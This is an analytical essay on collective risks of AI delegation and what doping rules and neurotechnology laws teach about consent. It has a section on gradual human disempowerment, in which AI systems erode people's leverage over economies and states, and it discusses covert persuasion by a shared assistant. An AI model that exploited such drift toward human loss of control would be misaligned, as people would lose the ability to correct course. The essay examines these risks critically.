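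A bias too small for any user to notice can still matter a great deal to everyone else. Suppose a thousand analysts estimate a company's value, and each is typically wrong by about 10%. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average estimate is typically off by only about 0.3%. Now suppose all the analysts use the same agent, and an update raises its estimates of this company's value by 1%. No analyst could detect a 1% bias among errors of 10%, but because the bias is shared, it doesn't cancel out. The average is now off by about 1%, roughly three times as much as before.

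Asking each user to be vigilant is therefore not enough. Someone comparing a thousand estimates from before the update with a thousand from after it would have a better than even chance of spotting the bias, but usually only the vendor has that much data. This is a good reason to give independent auditors access to that data.

The political evidence is less alarming. Eight weeks of covert persuasion in the study by Velez and colleagues would have moved a vote by only about one percentage point. If half of 100 million voters used the same assistant, that shift among them would still change 500,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But a company that tried this would have to hide it from its own staff and outside researchers for weeks, and the study's participants partly noticed. Newspaper owners have long influenced elections too, but anyone can buy a newspaper and see its slant, whereas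 an assistant talks to each user privately and can tell different users different things.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement on brain devices describes a more personal form of influence. It says that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could, like language models, both draw on and shape their users' thoughts and preferences. A device that could measure someone's reaction to each message might reveal which messages influence them. This would make a large difference only if the measurements became much more informative than those from the 2012 headsets.

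Many people can also act together without anybody intending it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) is about one such risk in wealth management, where AI advisers could lead many investors to sell at the same time. Investors who decide for their own reasons mostly sell on different days, so other people can easily buy the shares. If one AI adviser tells them all to sell on the same day, there may be too few buyers and the price can fall sharply, even if the advice would have been sensible for any one of them alone. This hurts anyone who has to sell that day, including people who have never taken advice from an AI.

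### Gradual disempowerment

The analyst's firm can fix a bad update or replace a vendor. It is harder to fix a situation in which so many people have delegated so much that nobody is in a position to insist on changes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole, through a long series of individually sensible decisions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

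1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, though often imperfectly. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't function without human work.
3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition speeds this up, since a company or state that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.
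4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

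The second step matters most. Suppose taxes on people's work supply 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of workers go on strike, the government loses 8% of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. If most of the revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, and taxes on work supply only 10%, the same strike costs the government 1%. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking gives them much less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They add that even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and that automated forces would remove this check.

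Citizens can lose leverage over the state even if AI systems obey every instruction. An official who uses an agent to assess benefit claims may get faster and fairer decisions, and the claimants may be pleased. But each such choice slightly reduces how much the state needs its citizens, and the official has no reason to take this into account. In that respect, citizens' leverage is a public good, like the knowledge in the model of collapse. One person who refuses to delegate gives up the benefits and preserves almost none of the leverage.

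Obvious remedies can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend but would depend on the government for it. Kulveit and colleagues say people would then rely on the state, rather than the economy, to serve their interests, and the state would have less reason to do so. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest first measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

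### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain almost no opposition. Their feedback loops all make things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

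There are already signs of resistance. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. People who object to a data centre may not object to the AI assistant it runs, but a gradual, unopposed loss of human control seems less likely if the industry is this unpopular.

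Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, because conflict over AI could itself be highly disruptive. It might begin before the technology is powerful, since people react to what they expect, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works only while people still have some leverage, and that a state with very good surveillance could stop a protest before it started. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will object strongly enough while objecting still works.

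The link between economic usefulness and political power is also looser than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains thoroughly democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. These examples suggest that existing democracies could survive a fall in the value of human work. They don't show that democracy would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed, because pensioners have working relatives and Norway still relies on human officials, judges and soldiers.

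The probability of any of this is hard to estimate. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the argument that a loss of influence would become permanent is weaker. Even so, no individual's consent can cover this risk, because everyone could lose the ability to change course later.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a version of this question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's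 work on AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro reports.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

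Everyone involved has a commercial interest in how the public sees their company, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do. They also agree more than their tone suggests, since they all say people should stay in charge and they all sell systems that do more and more of people's work.

Amodei's distinction is useful for individual decisions. People who favour handing over more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. If the cars crash less often than human drivers, there is a good case for using them, and a city can count the crashes and withdraw permission if they increase. But people disagree about what a good result would be when deciding who gets medical treatment or credit, so no accident record can settle whether the AI does it better.

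But the distinction does not address the risk Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their account, officials delegate one task after another, each for good reasons, until elected politicians are approving plans they could not have written and cannot easily check. Nobody ever decides that AI should govern. The analyst who gives final approval to an agent's ratings is in the same position as these politicians, on a smaller scale. A politician who sincerely promised never to hand over government could still end up in that position. A better safeguard might be to ask, for each important task, whether people could take it back and how quickly.

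### Rivalry between states

A country that delegates to AI more slowly may worry about falling behind faster ones. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the main pressures to adopt AI, and Mills reports that Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its enemies use them first. Security is then a reason to integrate faster, even for people who would prefer that nobody did.

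Brain–computer interfaces have become part of this competition. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, warns that China is overtaking the United States. The commission is an advisory body created by the US Congress, and the paper does not necessarily represent its official position. The paper notes that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implantable interface for commercial use. The Chinese government made the technology a national priority in July 2025. Funding for the main US government programme in neurobiology has fallen by about half in three years.

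The paper gives three reasons why leadership matters: treating patients, improving soldiers' abilities and training AI models on brain data. Treatment is by far the best supported. The paper suggests that soldiers might control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought", but for this it cites only a 2019 magazine article and a blog post about the law of war. It also reports that many implants fail after the first year and that most require surgery at specialised hospitals. An army would probably have to solve both problems before it could equip healthy soldiers in significant numbers, whereas ordinary drone controllers require no surgery.

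Most of the recommendations would get implants to patients sooner. The staff want a single ethics review for trials that take place at several hospitals, clearer guidance on the data that regulators expect, and a national office to coordinate the six agencies involved. They also want implants included in a programme that could cut the wait between approval and public insurance coverage from about a year to two months. These changes would help paralysed patients whether or not China is ahead. In the two-applicant game, this means the direct benefit g is large, so this part of the race is unlikely to be wasteful.

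More worryingly, the paper presents privacy and security rules as a handicap, saying that China has none specific to neural data "to slow them down". If each country weakened its protections to keep up with the other, both populations would lose privacy without either country gaining a lead. The loss would fall on the people whose brain recordings trained the models, most of them patients who had little choice about using the device.

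The US government is also trying to slow its rival, China. On 22 October 2026, the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposed new limits on American investment in several countries, including China. The Treasury argues that American investors bring companies money and also intangible benefits that help them succeed. The rule would ban most new private investments, of any size, in Chinese companies that develop or produce brain–computer interfaces, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026). Investors could still buy most publicly traded shares. It would also ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December.

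The clause on brain–computer interfaces covers headsets, implants and the software for both, with no technical threshold. A start-up that makes relaxation headsets would therefore face the same ban as a supplier to the Chinese army. The same rule bans investment in quantum sensing only if the technology is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The Treasury accepts that the restrictions on biotechnology could create public health risks and harm American businesses, and asks how to target them better. Limiting the clause to military and surveillance uses would be an obvious way, though it is hard to prove what a general-purpose device is for.

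It is also unclear how much the ban would achieve. If Chinese companies in the field can raise most of what they need at home, losing American money would not slow them much. The ban would not make any device safer for its users or the people around them, because it regulates who funds the technology and not how it works.

Security can also be a reason for a single firm to adopt AI. Suppose the investment firm has a 10% chance each year of a serious intrusion. An AI system that monitors the network for intruders would cut this to 6%, and giving the analysts' agents access to every file would then raise it to 9%. If the firm did both, it could truthfully tell clients that AI had made their data safer. But the data would be safer still if the firm kept the monitoring and restricted the agents' access.

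## What does doping regulation teach?

The investment firm can restrict its own agents, but it can't control what analysts at other firms use to get ahead. Sports bodies can make rules for all competitors. For decades they have banned drugs that some adult athletes would knowingly choose to take, so doping regulation is probably the best-developed example of collective governance overriding individual consent to enhancement.

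### How the rules treat consent

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the code that sports federations and national agencies apply around the world. The next version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, the agency can ban a substance or method that meets any two of three criteria:

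- It enhances sporting performance or has the potential to do so.
- It poses an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health.
- It violates the "spirit of sport", which WADA describes through values such as fair play, respect and courage.

WADA can therefore ban a drug that isn't dangerous or doesn't work. It also bans anything that could hide the use of another banned substance. Athletes cannot challenge its decision to list a drug. The 2021 code based the first two criteria on scientific evidence or experience, but the new one bases them on WADA's own determination after consulting an expert group. This gives athletes little protection if WADA is wrong. Kayser and de Block (2020), in *Would relaxation of the anti-doping rule lead to Red Queen effects?*, argue that many listed substances lack good evidence of either benefit or harm.

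Under doping rules, an athlete's informed consent to the risks of a drug is no defence. Athletes accept the rules as a condition of taking part, and they commit a violation if a laboratory finds a banned substance in their sample, even if they did not mean to take it. An athlete whose drink somebody spiked has still broken the rule, though the degree of fault affects the penalty. Kayser and de Block cite an estimate that up to 40% of athletes who test positive may not have intended to dope.

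The main exception is medical. An athlete who needs a banned drug as treatment can apply for an exemption. An exam board that banned AI could similarly make an exception for a candidate whose disability makes writing difficult.

The spirit of sport is the weakest of the three criteria. *Neurodoping in Chess to Enhance Mental Stamina* points out that honesty and respect for the rules, two of the values WADA has listed, cannot justify a ban, because taking a drug is dishonest only if a rule already forbids it. A better justification would explain why athletes have reason to want the rule.

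### What athletes would choose together

Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* (2012), offers a justification of this kind. A rational athlete, Chwang argues, would rank four possible policies as follows, from best to worst:

1. Only this athlete may dope.
2. Nobody may dope.
3. Everybody may dope.
4. Everybody except this athlete may dope.

Two factual premises explain why the second policy ranks above the third. The harm premise is that doping harms the people who do it, mainly through side effects but also through the time and money it takes. The treadmill premise is that doping may make an athlete faster but gives no competitive advantage if the others dope too. So if everybody may dope, an athlete suffers the harm without becoming more likely to win. The same reasoning applies in the game with two job applicants.

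Chwang then adds two moral premises. A sports body should not let some athletes dope while forbidding others, which rules out the first and fourth policies. Within limits, it should also give athletes what they want. Since they prefer the second policy to the third, it should ban doping.

Individual consent does not settle the matter because each athlete can decide only for themselves whether to take a drug. Athletes need a common rule to have the option of competing in a sport where nobody does.

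Chwang accepts that concern for athletes' welfare motivates the ban, but denies that this makes it objectionably paternalistic, because the athletes want the ban too. Chwang also doesn't think the ban is wrongly coercive, since a league that forbids doping is offering a place on certain terms, much as it might require players to wear socks of a certain colour.

The comparison with socks works best when people can comfortably turn the offer down. A talented cyclist who dislikes the rules can still ride a bicycle and earn a living another way. An analyst whose whole profession forbade AI would have a stronger complaint. Chwang defends bans only by large private sports bodies and takes no position on whether a state may impose them.

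The argument also doesn't require sports bodies to stop every wasteful race. Chwang compares several cases:

- Ice hockey players used to go without helmets for a slight advantage, although they all ended up less safe. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979.
- Cyclists buy expensive carbon-fibre parts to keep up with one another. The harm is small, so a ban may not be worth the trouble.
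- Athletes train harder because their rivals do. But spectators want to see trained athletes, and a limit on private practice would be hard to enforce.
- American college sport does limit practice, partly because students who train more have less time for their education.

An AI subscription, like carbon-fibre parts, costs money but does little other damage. Students who let AI do their coursework are more like the college athletes, because they may lose part of their education to a competition that does not reward learning. A rule that protects their education is easier to justify than one that only saves them $20 a month.

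### Athletes and musicians

Chwang contrasts an athlete with a musician who takes a beta-blocker, a prescription drug that can calm performance nerves. The musician may be competing for future work, but listeners also care how good the music sounds. If every musician took the drug and played better, audiences would benefit even if the same people got the jobs. In elite sport, people mainly care who wins. If every sprinter ran 1% faster, the crowd would see nearly the same race.

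So the argument for a ban is weaker where absolute quality matters. The analyst's ordinary work is more like the musician's than the sprinter's, because clients want accurate ratings and don't much care which analyst is best. If AI makes every analyst's ratings more accurate, a ban would deprive clients of that accuracy. The argument for a ban is much stronger for a cover letter, which an employer reads only to compare applicants.

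Many cases are mixed. An audition ranks musicians for a single place in an orchestra, but its purpose is to find out who will play well afterwards. If the winner can take beta-blockers at every concert, there is little reason to forbid them at the audition. Similarly, forbidding AI in a job interview makes sense if the employer needs to know what the applicant can do unaided, but is harder to defend if the person hired will use AI all day.

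### Do the two premises hold?

Kayser and de Block reject the treadmill premise because people respond differently to the same treatment. In one study, 742 inactive people followed the same training programme for 20 weeks. Their aerobic capacity rose by 19% on average, but about 5% hardly improved and about another 5% improved by 40%. If responses to drugs vary similarly, universal doping would change who wins, and some athletes would be better off.

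Chwang anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, athletes seldom have good reason to believe that they would respond unusually well. Second, even if they knew, at most three runners in a race with a hundred runners and three prizes would gain from allowing doping. Third, whenever one athlete would win a prize only if doping were allowed, another would win it only if doping were banned. The prizes are the same either way, so the harm of doping makes a ban better.

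The last reply is the most convincing because it works even if doping completely changes the ranking. But it requires a fixed set of prizes, which is realistic for medals but not for most work. The first reply also applies poorly to AI. Anyone can try an AI tool for a week and see how much it helps, and the least experienced customer-support workers gained the most from theirs. People who know they would benefit have no reason to want a ban, so supporters of a ban can't claim to be giving everyone what they want.

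Kayser and de Block also doubt that athletes would escalate to dangerous doses, because the best dose is often not the highest one. A shooter who takes a beta-blocker to steady their hands, for example, will shoot worse after taking too much. Apart from East Germany's state programme, they find little evidence of unusually high rates of illness or death among athletes before modern anti-doping. They also note that former Tour de France cyclists have tended to live longer than other people. This comparison is weak evidence, since people fit enough to ride the Tour would probably live longer anyway.

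Chwang's main example is EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. It can be safe in small amounts, but Chwang thinks that larger doses keep improving performance well after they become dangerous. One answer is to cap the dose. In 1997 the International Cycling Union limited red cells to 50% of a rider's blood. Chwang replies that safe levels differ between people, and that once a sports body is paying for tests, looking for any trace costs no more than looking for a high concentration.

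That reply depends on having a substance to measure. If a university let students ask AI for hints but not answers, no blood test would show which they had asked for. A complete ban is sometimes easier to enforce, for example in an exam room where no devices are allowed. In coursework, both rules are difficult to enforce, so ease of enforcement is no longer a reason to prefer a complete ban.

Critics also question the harm premise, asking why sport should forbid the harms of drugs when it accepts those of collisions and punishing training. The philosopher Devine answers that some risks are inherent in a sport, like those of punches in boxing, while others are incidental, like those of steroids. This is a good reason to remove unnecessary dangers, but it applies only to drugs that are dangerous. Kayser and de Block, for example, find no evidence that meldonium, a banned drug, poses a relevant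 health risk to healthy people.

Chwang agrees that the argument does not support banning harmless drugs. If a drug made people stronger and lengthened their lives without side effects, all athletes would want permission to use it, and Chwang thinks forbidding it would be perverse. For AI, this may be the most important limit on the argument. An assistant that saves time and leaves its user's skills intact is much like that drug, while one that gradually makes its user unable to work alone is more like a harmful drug. The evidence suggests that both kinds of assistant exist.

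### The choice facing people who refuse

Another argument against doping is that it is coercive. If sports bodies lifted the ban, any athlete who wanted to win would have to take drugs, so in a sense the others would be forcing them to. Devine is unpersuaded because athletes raise the demands on their rivals all the time. A gymnast who learns a more dangerous routine makes it harder for everyone else to win safely, but does not coerce them. The same objection applies to the analyst's case, where colleagues who refuse to use an agent are worse off but no one has threatened them.

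Devine is more worried about people who actually pressure athletes. Coaches, parents, clubs and governments may push an athlete to take drugs, and some may administer them secretly. Checking that every athlete had freely agreed would require intrusive monitoring, so Devine prefers a ban that protects the most vulnerable. A firm that ordered junior staff to wear an always-on recording device would raise a similar worry. It may be easier to forbid such orders than to find out which staff freely agreed.

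A later defence of the ban avoids the idea of coercion. In *“Natural” Talents and Dedication*, the bioethicist Thomas Murray recalls that when he began interviewing athletes around 1980, he expected them to resent anti-doping rules. Instead, they described unhappy choices. Where drugs worked, athletes could compete without them and expect almost certain disappointment, take them, or give up on elite competition.

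These athletes' situation is a problem even if nobody is coercing them. Sports bodies award victory and public recognition, so it is reasonable to expect them to give people a fair chance at both. If athletes have to risk serious illness to have that chance, the contest penalises those who reasonably refuse the risk. By the same reasoning, athletes who lost because they refused a safe and effective drug would have little ground for complaint.

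This seems a better basis for AI rules than coercion. A student who refuses to let a chatbot write their essays because they want to learn to write is acting reasonably. A university that gives them lower marks than classmates who learned less is treating them badly, because it can change how it awards marks. An employer also owes something to its customers, so if an analyst refuses a harmless tool that catches serious errors, the firm may reasonably prefer a colleague who uses it.

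### What enforcement costs

Whatever justifies the ban, honest athletes have to live with its enforcement. Kayser and de Block describe athletes who must report where they are around the clock, all year, so that officers can arrive unannounced. An officer then watches the athlete urinate to make sure the sample is genuine.

Even so, the tests seem to miss most doping. In 2018, 1.42% of samples tested positive, according to LawInSport's *WADA publishes 2018 Testing Figures Report* (2020), and in 2023, 0.80% did, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Survey estimates are much higher. In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year, and 22.6% at some time.

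These studies add a known amount of chance to people's answers to protect those who admit to doping. Suppose 900 athletes each secretly roll a die. Those who roll 1 to 4 answer whether they have doped, and those who roll 5 or 6 answer whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. Nobody else can tell which question an athlete answered, so a yes doesn't reveal that they have doped. About 300 people get the second question, and about 150 of them will say yes. If there are 240 yeses in total, about 90 came from the 600 people who got the doping question, so roughly 15% have doped.

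The method fails if people ignore the instructions. Sagoe and colleagues found that an average of about 29% did so in the studies that checked. If everyone answered at random, the estimate would approach 50% even if nobody had doped. Two sporting events in 2011 show how large the uncertainty can be. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports the positive tests and the first survey results, and *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) provides the second survey results.

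| Measure | World Championships in Athletics | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Doped in the past year, first survey method | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Doped in the past year, second survey method | 21.2% | 10.6% |

The two survey methods even give different answers about which event had more doping. Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher figure is more accurate, and say that most estimates for elite sport fall between 0 and 25%. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports that between 6.5% and 9.2% of elite American athletes, when asked directly, admitted using something prohibited in the past year without an exemption.

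On any of these estimates, surveys still find far more doping than tests do. According to Sagoe and colleagues, 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes receive a sanction each year. If 14% dope, an athlete who dopes has at most about a one in twenty chance of a sanction in a given year. This comparison is rough because the surveys and the tests cover different people.

Low detection rates matter especially for Chwang's argument, which assumes that sports bodies can enforce the ban. If they can't, athletes who obey it get the worst of the four outcomes, because others dope and they don't. An employer that forbids AI in applications but can't detect it puts honest applicants in the same position. It would treat them better by allowing AI or choosing a different test.

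Sport has unusually good resources for solving this problem but hasn't solved it. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that WADA approved a $56.3 million budget for 2027. The United States has withheld $11.4 million in contributions to protest WADA's handling of the cases of 23 Chinese swimmers. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, compared doping to crime, which societies also never eliminate. The comparison is fair, since a law against theft can be worthwhile even if some thieves escape. But unlike a law against theft, which usually helps victims, a doping ban can leave honest competitors worse off if hardly anyone else obeys it.

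### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, tried the opposite policy by letting athletes use drugs that other competitions ban. It offered $1 million for beating a world record. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 participants had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*).

Only one of the 22 events produced a time under a world record. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against a record of 20.88, wearing a type of suit that the Olympics had long banned. A Bangor University commentary on the competition reported that athletes who said they were clean won three events. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, 0.21 seconds slower than his personal best.

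One small event is weak evidence that the drugs barely work. With 42 people spread over 22 events, an unenhanced athlete could win because few strong rivals had entered. Athletes who wanted to stay eligible for the Olympics had good reason to stay away. Eight weeks is a short time, the suit may have helped Gkolomeev as much as the drugs did, and nobody measured how the same athletes would have performed without either. World records are also hard to beat, particularly if some of the people who set them were doping.

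The event was an even poorer test of Chwang's argument, which is about relative advantage. Even if every athlete had broken a record, each might still have been no more likely to win than before. One evening also can't show the long-term effects on health or whether doses would rise over several seasons.

The Enhanced Games show that people who dislike one set of rules can sometimes start another competition. Because they have that option, the doping ban in ordinary sport restricts their freedom less. The option would help less if the new competition attracted so much money that clean athletes could no longer make a living elsewhere. The Games' parent company has an interest in that happening because it also sells many of the drugs to the public.

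### Drugs and engines in chess

Chess has rules against both drugs and AI. *Neurodoping in Chess to Enhance Mental Stamina* reports that the World Chess Federation warns against modafinil, Ritalin and Adderall, drugs that healthy people sometimes take to concentrate. At the 2008 Chess Olympiad, officials treated Vassily Ivanchuk's refusal to take a drug test as doping, though he was later cleared.

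These drugs probably do not make a grandmaster better at chess, because skill at that level depends mostly on chess-specific expertise built over years of practice. They might help a tired player keep up their usual standard late in a tournament, but some researchers consider modafinil and Ritalin no more dangerous than caffeine, which players may use. Both of Chwang's factual premises are therefore uncertain in chess. Many elite players also find the drug tests intrusive or insulting.

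Chess engines are different because one running on an ordinary phone plays far better than any human, so a single consultation at a critical moment can decide a game. Chess has three rules for engines. Players may not consult one during a game over the board, but they may use engines as much as they like to prepare. In international correspondence chess, where players work from home and have days to think about each move, they may also consult engines during the game.

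The main reason for the difference is practical. Officials at a tournament can search players and watch them for a few hours, but nobody can watch a correspondence player for months. A ban in correspondence play would therefore mostly handicap honest players.

Allowing engines has changed what correspondence chess measures. The great majority of games between leading players now end in draws. A simple model shows why. Suppose the stronger player makes a losing mistake in 20% of games and the weaker player in 40%, independently, and a game is drawn unless exactly one of them makes such a mistake. If engines prevent nine in ten of these mistakes, the results change as follows.

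| Result | Without engines | With engines |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player wins | 32% | 4% |
| Weaker player wins | 12% | 2% |
| Draw | 56% | 94% |

The quality of play rises enormously, but it takes many more games to find out who is better. The ranking mostly becomes harder to see, as with AI-written cover letters. This differs from both accounts of doping, in which the ranking either stays clear because everyone improves equally or shifts to favour a new group of people who respond well. The better games may be worth it for people who enjoy deep analysis or want to know the truth about a position, but probably not for people who want a contest.

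Players can also end up having to prepare with engines just to keep up, since a player who doesn't may play into a line that the opponent has studied at home. But engines also give excellent advice to players without an expensive coach. And because players compete without the engine, they have good reason to understand its moves, as professional Go players do.

### What carries over to AI

The case for a common rule is strong in sport because people mainly want to know who is best, one body governs all the competitors, and the contest takes place at a definite time and place. Few uses of AI share all three features.

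| Setting | Is rank the main point? | Can one body bind all competitors? | Is there a bounded event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-board chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correspondence chess | Yes | Yes | No |
| University exam | Partly, since it also tests learning | Yes, for that university's students | Yes |
| Hiring round | Yes for applicants, less so for the employer | Yes, for that employer's applicants | The interview is, but the cover letter isn't |
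| The analyst's daily reports | No | A firm can bind its own staff, and a professional body might bind more | No |

The governing body matters because a rule that covers only some competitors lets the rest take advantage of it. Chwang calls doping a trivial problem compared with pollution because sport has such a body, although the enforcement figures suggest that "trivial" is too strong. A university can bind everyone who takes its exam, but an investment firm that gave up AI while its competitors kept it would only lose clients.

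Restricting use only during a bounded event, such as an exam, may be even more useful for AI than for drugs. A steroid taken in winter can still help in summer, so testers have to monitor athletes outside competition. A chatbot can write an answer for a candidate only if the candidate can reach it, so keeping devices out of the exam room solves most of the problem without surveillance of private life. What candidates learned from AI beforehand is their own knowledge, and there is usually no reason to exclude it. Implants would undermine this solution, because a candidate can't leave one at the door, and switching it off might also remove a function they need for medical reasons.

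Two other parts of the doping model fit AI poorly. WADA can ban a drug at all times, only during competitions or only in particular sports. But one student can use an AI model to learn while another in the same course uses it to do their work, so a list of banned models could not separate good uses from bad ones. A worker barred from using AI could also lose their livelihood, whereas an athlete who breaks the rules loses a place in sport, so an employer would need stronger evidence of harm than WADA does before imposing a general ban.

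The colleague who lost the promotion could still ask the firm to include an unaided exercise in the next promotion round and leave everyone free to use agents for the rest of the year. This would make sense if the senior job involves judging companies when the agent is wrong or unavailable. If the job never requires unaided judgement, the exercise would only reward a skill the firm doesn't need.

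## What do neurotechnology laws leave to consent?

Doping rules bind athletes whatever risks they are willing to accept. Laws on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system) vary much more in what they leave to consent. Suppose a company sells the analyst a headband that measures concentration, and the investment firm wants all its staff to wear one. In many places, the company needs only the buyer's agreement, but the firm may be breaking the law even if every analyst signs a consent form.

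The main rules differ in whether a person's consent makes a practice lawful:

| Rule | What it covers | Does consent make the practice lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws | Companies' handling of consumers' neural data | Yes, and the company has to get it first |
| Montana's law on genetic and neural data | Companies' handling of consumers' neural data | Yes, with separate consent for passing the data on |
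| California's privacy law | Larger companies' handling of neural data | The company can usually go ahead without it, but the person can limit some uses |
| Chile's constitution, as its Supreme Court applied it in 2023 | Research on a customer's brain data | Yes, if the person agreed specifically to the research |
| EU AI Act | AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | No, with exceptions for medical and safety uses |
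| California's AB 1883 | Employers' use of AI tools to infer emotions or collect neural data | No, with exceptions for safety and some federal work |
| EU device rules | Sale of non-medical brain stimulators that work from outside the skull | No, the maker has to meet safety requirements |

### Laws based on permission

The US state laws treat brain data as especially sensitive personal information. Colorado was the first to do so explicitly, in 2024. Piedmont Exedra's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* lists Connecticut, Montana and Vermont among the other states that already protect it to some extent. It also lists five states that considered new bills in 2026.

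Colorado's law covers brain data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it might not apply to a headband maker that only guesses its customers' moods. Connecticut's law covers the brain and spinal cord but not the nerves in the rest of the body, which could leave out a wristband that picks up signals in the arm. Both laws also exclude people acting as employees, so an analyst in Colorado could refuse to let the headband's maker process their data but would have no such right against their employer.

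California's privacy law covers the staff of larger private employers. But it lets a company collect neural data without asking first, and people who object have to tell the company to use the data only for certain necessary purposes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), which summarises the existing law, adds that a company may charge these people more if the difference reasonably reflects the value of their data. People in California therefore have to act to protect their neural data, while people in Connecticut are protected by default.

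Even a strict consent rule may leave people with a poor choice. Bublitz and colleagues warn that stronger neural-data laws could still let companies require users to accept secondary uses of their data in order to access a service. The headband's buyer could then have to either let the company train its AI on their recordings or give up using a product they have already paid for.

In *Girardi v. Emotiv*, Chile's Supreme Court ruled in August 2023 that a company needed a customer's specific consent in advance to use his brain data for research. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity in the brain, and Emotiv kept his recordings on its servers for research. The company argued that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it could use the data once it had anonymized it. The court found that accepting general terms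 was not enough and ordered Emotiv to delete the data. It relied partly on a 2021 amendment that made Chile the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution.

The ruling sets stricter requirements for consent, but consent that meets them still settles the matter. If Emotiv had described the research clearly and Girardi had agreed, the court's main objection would not have applied. Relying on consent suits this case because the harm was mostly to Girardi's control over his own data.

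Other countries may not need a constitutional amendment to reach the same result. Since 2017, some scholars have called for new human rights to protect the mind, or "neurorights". *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* reports that this debate seems to be ending, and that several international bodies see no evident need for new rights. The Neurorights Foundation has removed the call for them from its website's mission statement. Bublitz and colleagues likewise rely on existing rights to privacy, health and mental integrity. How courts and regulators apply existing rights therefore matters more than the disagreement about new ones.

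The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it cannot directly regulate medical devices. It could easily pursue a headband maker that sold recordings after promising to keep them private, but would find it harder if the maker had disclosed the sale in its terms.

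In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend a framework to Congress, but it would not itself require companies to get consent or forbid any use of the data. The study would also cover information such as eye movements, voice and heart rate that can reveal a person's mental state without measuring the brain. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

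### Bans that consent can't waive

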